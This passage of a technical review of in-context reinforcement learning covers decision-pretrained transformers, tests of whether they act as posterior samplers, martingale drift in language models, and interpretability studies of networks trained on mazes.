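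Noise may not be the only cause of DPT's decline. The contexts came from a player who knew the best arm, so they were not compliant. Including her random pulls, she chose the best arm with probability 0.87 and each other arm with probability 0.07. Before considering the reward, an ideal predictor trained on these contexts would therefore multiply the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any particular rival, was the best one by 13. Online, the model chose the pull itself, so it would be treating its own guess as evidence of which arm was best, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. The two training sets differ in both noise and the share of expert pulls, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed.

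Someone could also falsify the rewards in a context. If a Dark Room record falsely shows a reward on some square, an ideal DPT model will go there, because every record in its training data was true. A return-maximising agent with no reason to distrust the record would do the same. When the player finds no reward there, the record and the new observation together are inconsistent with every training task.

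Training on false records would change this. Suppose 5% of the reward reports in the training contexts were wrong, but the labels still came from the true task. One reported reward would raise a square's probability of being the goal from 1% to 16%, and a second on the same square would raise it to 78%. An ideal predictor would learn to check, or at least to wait for more evidence, without being trained to seek reward. Interpreting a model's resistance to false rewards therefore requires knowing whether its training data contained any.

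### Hundreds of tasks

*Vintix II* (2026) trained a DPT model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. The researchers held out another 46 tasks. They scored the model on a scale where random play gets 0% and the task's demonstrator gets 100%.

With 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations in its context, the model scored 102% on the unseen driving tasks, 100% and 92% in two of the domains that involve controlling physical systems and buildings, and 78% in a domain about managing energy in buildings. On unseen tasks in Meta-World, where a robot arm manipulates objects, it scored 63 percentage points higher than an earlier model based on algorithm distillation.

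In eight of the ten domains, the model did about as well without demonstrations as with them. This doesn't show that it explored well in all eight, because it may have needed little information about the task. In most domains, performance hardly changed when the researchers varied the demonstrations from 500 to 4,000 steps, and on some of the training tasks the model played almost as well as the demonstrator from the first episode.

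The model fell behind in Meta-World and in Bi-DexHands, where two robot hands work together. The kind of novelty seems to matter. Without demonstrations, the model scored 85% on Meta-World's training tasks with new goal positions but struggled on new tasks. *Vintix II* concludes that such models are good at exploiting what they know but are still limited in their ability to explore. It also cites earlier arguments that adapting to new Meta-World tasks without extra information is unrealistic, so even a capable return-maximising agent might do badly on them.

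The way the researchers made the contexts may partly explain this, though that is an inference. They started with demonstrators who already knew each task and added varying amounts of noise to their actions. These contexts were not compliant either, so self-delusion may also have hurt the model when it started with an empty context.

The architecture also prevents the model from acting in any domain whose observations or actions have a new format, even if it has learned to seek reward. Tasks with the same kinds of observations and actions share an input module and an output module, and the model has no modules for other formats.

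## What trained models compute, tested from outside and inside

DPT's success on held-out goals in Dark Room suggests that trained models, unlike the ideal model in Theorem 1, do not compute an exact posterior over their training tasks. To investigate what they compute instead, researchers can change the context and compare the action probabilities, or examine the network's internal activity.

### Two conditions for a posterior sampler

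*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* takes the first approach. It calls a model a posterior sampler if there is some prior over tasks and some rule $\mathcal{K}$ for acting in a known task such that, for every context $D$,

$$\pi(a \mid D) = \sum_\tau \mathcal{K}(a \mid \tau)\, p(\tau \mid D).$$

The model is a Thompson sampler if $\mathcal{K}$ always picks the best action, and it imitates a weaker player under uncertainty if $\mathcal{K}$ is that player's policy. The prior can be anything, whereas Theorem 1 uses the distribution of training tasks. A model that fails the paper's tests therefore still fails them under a broader prior.

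The first condition concerns the *sufficient statistic* of a context, a summary that contains everything the context reveals about the task. For a bandit with normally distributed rewards and a known noise level, it consists of the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm. Suppose two pulls of arm 1 returned 0.2 and then 0.8. The probability of these rewards, if the arm's true average is $\mu$, depends on

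$$(0.2-\mu)^2 + (0.8-\mu)^2 = 2\mu^2 - 2\mu + 0.68.$$

If both pulls had returned 0.5, the same sum would be $2\mu^2 - 2\mu + 0.5$. The two sums differ by 0.18 for every $\mu$, so the difference cancels in Bayes' rule and both contexts lead to the same posterior. A return of 0.8 followed by 0.2 also leads to that posterior. A posterior sampler must therefore give the same action probabilities in all three cases.

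The second condition is the *martingale property*, which means that the model's action probabilities must not drift on average when it continues its own context. Suppose there are two equally plausible kinds of machine at first, one where arm 1 wins 80% of the time and arm 2 wins 20%, and one where these numbers are swapped. After some evidence, the probability that arm 1 is the better arm is 0.6. The player now imagines pulling arm 1. She should expect a win with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A win would raise the 0.6 to 0.857 and a loss would lower it to 0.273, and the average of the two is

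$$0.56 \times 0.857 + 0.44 \times 0.273 = 0.6.$$

Each imagined result changes her belief, but imagination can't make her more confident on average. In general, if $D_n$ is a context of $n$ pulls and $D_{n+m}$ is the same context after the model has added $m$ pulls and rewards of its own, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\right] = \pi(a \mid D_n).$$

### How the models did

The researchers trained DPT on three kinds of bandits. Two had five arms, one with normally distributed rewards and the other with wins or losses. The third was a linear bandit with ten arms and two hidden weights. The network was about as large as Lee and colleagues', but it also received each pull's position in the context.

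Each invariance test used 5,000 new bandits with one context each and changed every context without changing its sufficient statistic. One change sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward. The other replaced each arm's rewards with random numbers that had the same average, which is impossible when the rewards are only wins and losses. Each test then checked whether the average change in the action probabilities was zero for every arm.

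DPT failed all 56 of these tests, which covered contexts of 25 to 500 pulls collected by either the model or another player. The largest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true average change were zero) was 0.0002, and many were below $10^{-300}$.

The drift test does not work on plain DPT because it predicts actions and cannot generate rewards. The researchers therefore built two variants with a second output for rewards. In each test, they let a variant continue a single starting context 5,000 times.

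| Model | What it learns to predict | Invariance tests | Drift tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | The best arm | Failed all | Not possible |
| DPT′ | The best arm and its reward | Failed all | Failed all |
| GDPT | The next pull and reward in a Thompson sampler's history | Failed all | Failed 78 of 80 |

Sensitivity to order could have explained some of these failures, since a transformer reads its input as a sequence and a posterior sampler for bandits should ignore order. The researchers therefore changed the architecture of DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect the output. Sorting then made no difference, but both models still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every drift test.

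*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains why a model's predictions can drift even if they don't depend on the order of past outcomes. For example, suppose a model that has seen $k$ wins and $l$ losses predicts a win with probability $k^2/(k^2 + l^2)$, whatever their order. After two wins and one loss, the prediction is 0.8. Another win would raise it to 0.9 and another loss would lower it to 0.5. If the model samples the outcome of the next pull from its own prediction, the new prediction will average 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the model becomes more confident on average without any new data.

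### How much the failures matter

With 5,000 samples, even a small effect can produce a tiny p-value. In a test on a five-armed bandit, an average change only a tenth as large as the typical variation between contexts already gives a p-value of about $4 \times 10^{-10}$. For DPT, sorting contexts of 50 pulls with normally distributed rewards gave a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-112}$, which corresponds to an average change of a third of a standard deviation. If sorting typically moved the probabilities by 0.03, the average shift would be around 0.01. The p-values show that the models are not exact posterior samplers, but not whether they are good approximations.

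*Total variation distance* directly measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, so it is 0.1 between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* plots the distance between each model's action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling, but gives no numerical values. It reports that the distance stayed above zero for DPT′ and GDPT in offline tests with normally distributed rewards. Yet DPT′ lost about as much reward in those tests as Thompson sampling did, and GDPT followed Thompson sampling closely both offline and online. So, as with UCB earlier, matching a posterior sampler's regret does not show that a model is one.

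Some of the distance may come from the paper's Thompson sampler. If it used the same inexact prior as Lee and colleagues' sampler, even an ideal DPT model would differ from it.

The modified contexts also differ from the training data. Fifty random pulls with continuous rewards have about a 1 in $3 \times 10^{64}$ chance of arriving in ascending order, so the network has never trained on anything like a sorted context. The replaced rewards have a standard deviation of almost 0.6, compared with 0.3 in training. A posterior sampler should ignore both changes, but a model that approximates one well on ordinary histories might still fail on these.

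The invariance tests on plain DPT also make assumptions about its implicit model of rewards. Sorting is harmless only if the arms' payouts do not change over time, and replacing rewards is harmless only if the noise has a fixed, known size. A network that treated widely scattered rewards as a sign of high noise could be a consistent Bayesian and still fail the second test. It would not match the training distribution, where the noise was constant, but the paper's definition allows it. The paper argues that DPT′ and GDPT meet the assumption by construction because their reward outputs are normal distributions. That is debatable, since the format of an output doesn't determine how the network interprets its input.

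DPT′ has a further problem in the drift test, though this is an inference from how the paper describes its training. It learned to predict the best arm together with that arm's reward, so in its continuations every pull looks like a pull of the best arm. Take the earlier bandit with a safe arm that always pays 0.5 and an unknown arm that pays 0.9 with probability 0.1 and 0.1 otherwise. An ideal DPT′ model samples the unknown arm a tenth of the time. Whenever it does, it invents a reward of 0.9, because the unknown arm is the best arm only when it pays that much. Reading this reward, it becomes certain of the unknown arm. The average probability of choosing the unknown arm thus rises from 0.1 to

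$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19.$$

This is self-delusion again, caused by treating an informed expert's results as the model's own. Even a perfectly trained DPT′ model would fail this test, so its failures are weak evidence of how well it was trained.

GDPT is a fairer test because it learned from a player who did not know the best arm. It came closest to passing on win-or-lose bandits with starting contexts of 50 pulls. When the model had collected those pulls itself, the five p-values ranged from 0.013 to 0.099, and 0.013 corresponds to a drift of only a twentieth of a standard deviation. With 300 or more pulls, all the p-values were below $10^{-100}$. Late in a run the probabilities barely differ between continuations, so a very small drift may be enough to make the model fail. Each result also comes from a single starting context, which may not be typical.

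These failures are not evidence for the agent view. A return-maximising agent that used Bayes' rule would base its choices on the posterior and the number of remaining pulls, so it would pass the invariance tests too. The drift test could in principle separate the views. With 100 pulls left in the last example, the return-maximising agent always tries the unknown arm, but after seeing the payout it stays with that arm only a tenth of the time. On average, its probability of choosing the arm therefore falls from 1 to 0.1, while a posterior sampler's stays at 0.1. To separate the views this way, researchers would need more than a p-value, because they would have to check whether a model's drift has the size and direction expected from planning ahead.

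### The same test on language models

The drift test was adapted from one that Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) describe for language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to make up the rest. If the company repeats this many times, the invented results should not change the predicted success rate on average. They call a violation an "introspective hallucination", because the model's own outputs change its prediction.

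Researchers gave models from 2020 to 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 flips of a biased coin and let them continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected from a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted within 50 samples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated in a third experiment, in which they read short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

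Falck and colleagues expected some failures on long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the pattern at each step, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore kept most continuations short and removed outliers. They also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. It shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and at closer to the Bayesian rate for the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been trained to follow instructions, which may explain why they satisfied the martingale property less well than GPT-3 in the coin experiment.

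The main reply accepts these results and disputes their importance. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, point out that prediction is scored by log loss. If the data come from a Bayesian reference model, the extra loss a network suffers is exactly the sum of the differences between its predictions and the reference's, measured by KL divergence:

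$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\; \text{KL}\left(b_t \,\|\, q_t\right),$$

where $b_t$ is the reference's prediction at step $t$ and $q_t$ the network's. A network can therefore violate the martingale property or depend on order and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian. With 256 coin flips in the context, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14B version. It was higher in a harder task, where the 7B model had to continue a series of number pairs: 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 after 100.

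Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. When the models had no information about positions, the order of the flips had no effect. When they had it, the worst order they sampled added between 0.005 and 0.010 bits of loss per flip, compared with about 0.002 for the average over orders. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) takes a similarly practical approach. It assumes language models are approximately Bayesian, acknowledges that this assumption fails in long continuations, and filters out the continuations that violate it.

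The same accounting would work for DPT. Suppose the posterior gives three arms probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model always outputs 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. A test on thousands of such contexts would show decisively that the model doesn't match the posterior, although the mismatch adds only 0.008 bits of log loss per prediction. But log loss is an imperfect guide to decisions. If the two leading arms should have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the model reverses them, the added loss is only about 0.001 bits, but a user who always takes the action the model rates most probable would choose the less probable arm.

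### Inside a model trained on mazes

Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same probabilities in different ways. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) used decision pretraining on two navigation problems and then examined the trained network. One was a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward. The other was a branching maze with up to 127 places, where the player can stay, go back one place, or enter one of two branches.

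The network receives each location in the maze as a list of ten random numbers, instead of the coordinates provided in Dark Room. The lists are new in every test maze, so the network has to infer the layout from a record of wandering through that maze. It has three layers and receives the record before the query.

In the grid, the network usually headed for the reward when it had appeared only once in the record. When the record showed only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in over 60% of runs, compared with 2% for random choices. It also outperformed conventional Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, even though the Q-learning programs trained on the same record until they stopped improving. In the tree, part of the advantage came from places the player had visited only after leaving the last reward. Q-learning assigns no value to these places, but the network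 had learned that a move can be reversed.

Fang and Rajan looked for the two standard ways of solving such problems. A *model-free* method stores how valuable each place is and moves towards higher values. To test for this, they trained a *probe*, a linear formula that estimates a quantity from the network's internal activity. In the tree, a probe could recover a place's value only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the whole journey. In the grid, it could recover values everywhere, but it predicted straight-line distance to the goal better than it predicted value based on the available moves. The network therefore seemed to represent the grid's geometry, with value as a by-product.

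A *model-based* method plans a route, so when choosing an action it should need information about the places between the player and the goal. Fang and Rajan estimated how much each remembered step contributed to the chosen action. Steps near the player or the goal mattered, but those in between had little or no influence. When they blocked the query's access to memories of the intermediate places, the network still chose correctly. They conclude that its strategy is neither model-free nor model-based in the standard sense.

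The proposed algorithm differs for each problem. In the grid, the network first joins remembered steps into a map. By the second layer, probes can read the player's position and the direction of the goal, and decisions get worse when memories near the player or the goal are blocked in that layer. The network then moves toward the goal.

In the tree, a player should enter a branch at only 6 of the 127 places, all of them on the path from the root to the reward. Everywhere else except at the reward, the right move is back to the parent. The network appears to mark the remembered steps that lie on this path. To act, it checks whether the current place appears in a marked memory and, if not, goes back to the parent. The network decided just as well when Fang and Rajan limited its last layer to memories of the current place, but did worse when they allowed only the unmarked memories of that place.

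The marks are intermediate results that the network stores in the representations of its memories before it processes the query. Probes could identify the marks close to the reward and those far from it in earlier layers than the marks in between. This suggests that the network builds the path by joining steps outwards from the reward.

This complicates the conclusion that the network doesn't plan. Some planning algorithms also work backwards from a goal and store the results, and a program that has done this can act later without retracing the route. Fang and Rajan's interventions exclude route planning at the moment of decision, but the network may do something like planning earlier. Their account of the grid is easier to distinguish from planning. If a wall stood between the player and the goal, a network that follows a direction would walk into it, while a planner would go around. The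 grids contained no such walls, so training didn't require the network to learn to go around them.

The evidence is also stronger for some steps than for others. A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Blocking the memories gives better evidence because it changed the decisions. A more direct test for the direction of the goal would be to alter the network's internal representation of that direction and check whether the move changes with it.

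### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

Theoretical results show what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. Lin and colleagues' constructions cover Thompson sampling. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) covers SARSA and actor-critic, two algorithms that learn from reward.

SARSA estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of its features. After each step it computes an error,

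$$\delta = r + \gamma\, w^\top \phi' - w^\top \phi,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $w$ the current weights, $\phi$ and $\phi'$ the features of the current and next state and action, and $\gamma$ a discount. Suppose the current action has an estimated value of 0.4 and the next one 0.6. If the reward is 0.5 and the discount 0.5, the error is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the first estimate was too low. SARSA then adds $\alpha \delta \phi$, averaged over the recent steps, to the weights, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction.

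One attention layer can do this if each column of the input holds $\phi$, $\gamma\phi'$ and $r$ for one step, except the last column, which holds the weights $w$. Attention compares columns by multiplying their entries and adding up the results. Liang and Lai choose the layer's parameters so that comparing the last column with a step's column gives exactly that step's $\delta$. The layer then multiplies each step's features by its $\delta$, sums over all the steps, and adds the result to $w$.

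They also study whether training finds these parameters. They train the network to reproduce SARSA's update and prove that training converges to the right solution if it starts close enough to it and the training problems are varied enough. In experiments with 5,000 random nine-state MDPs, the trained parameters matched the construction almost perfectly. On 100 new MDPs, repeatedly applying the network's updates earned about as much reward as applying SARSA's.

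This doesn't show what DPT learns. Liang and Lai's network was trained to reproduce SARSA's updates and received the value weights in its input, and a separate rule chose the actions. DPT is trained to predict an optimal action and can use any internal procedure that does so. The network that Fang and Rajan trained this way shows no sign of the long-range values that SARSA would produce. The proofs also use a simplified form of attention. A single head with the softmax attention of ordinary transformers did not match SARSA's updates, but two heads with another nonlinear form of attention did.

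This result suggests that knowing which algorithm a network runs is not enough to tell whether it is a simulator or an agent. The trained layer runs a procedure that improves a policy based on its consequences, as the agent view requires, but it learned to do so by imitating a teacher, which fits the simulator view.

### What would count as internal evidence

The simulator view would gain support if researchers found a representation of how likely each task is, and if editing it changed the action probabilities as the posterior formula predicts. In the nearest result, from a language model, Chlon and colleagues read the numbers of flips and ones almost perfectly from the activity of Qwen2.5-7B. They then copied a small part of this activity from one prompt into another with different counts. This restored 85 to 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying random parts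 did not. The model therefore uses the counts, which are the sufficient statistic for a coin.

But a return-maximising agent would need the same counts. They would favour the simulator view only if the network turned them into a probability for each expert and used those probabilities to mix the experts' actions. Fang and Rajan's mazes are poorly suited to testing this, because one reward reveals the goal and leaves little uncertainty to represent. Bandit tasks would be better, since researchers can calculate the posterior after every pull and look for it inside the network.

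Finding a goal that researchers could change without changing the network's beliefs would support the agent view. Fang and Rajan found that the network represents rewarded squares similarly across different grids, although their positions and appearance vary, so it has a general way of marking where the reward is. A network trained to avoid rewards would need this too. Stronger evidence would be an internal switch that made the network avoid the reward while still representing its location. Fang and Rajan do not report one. The small gridworld Decision Transformers have a comparable switch, the target return, but the user supplies it.

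Search over consequences would also favour the agent view, at least if it covered consequences that no expert in training had to consider. The closest finding so far is that the network joins steps backward in the tree mazes. To test whether this process responds to consequences, researchers could add a one-way door to a maze and show it in the record. If the network computed where each move leads, it would change its marks for every place whose best route now differs. If it had only learned which patterns of steps usually lie on the path to a reward, it would keep marking a route that the door had blocked.
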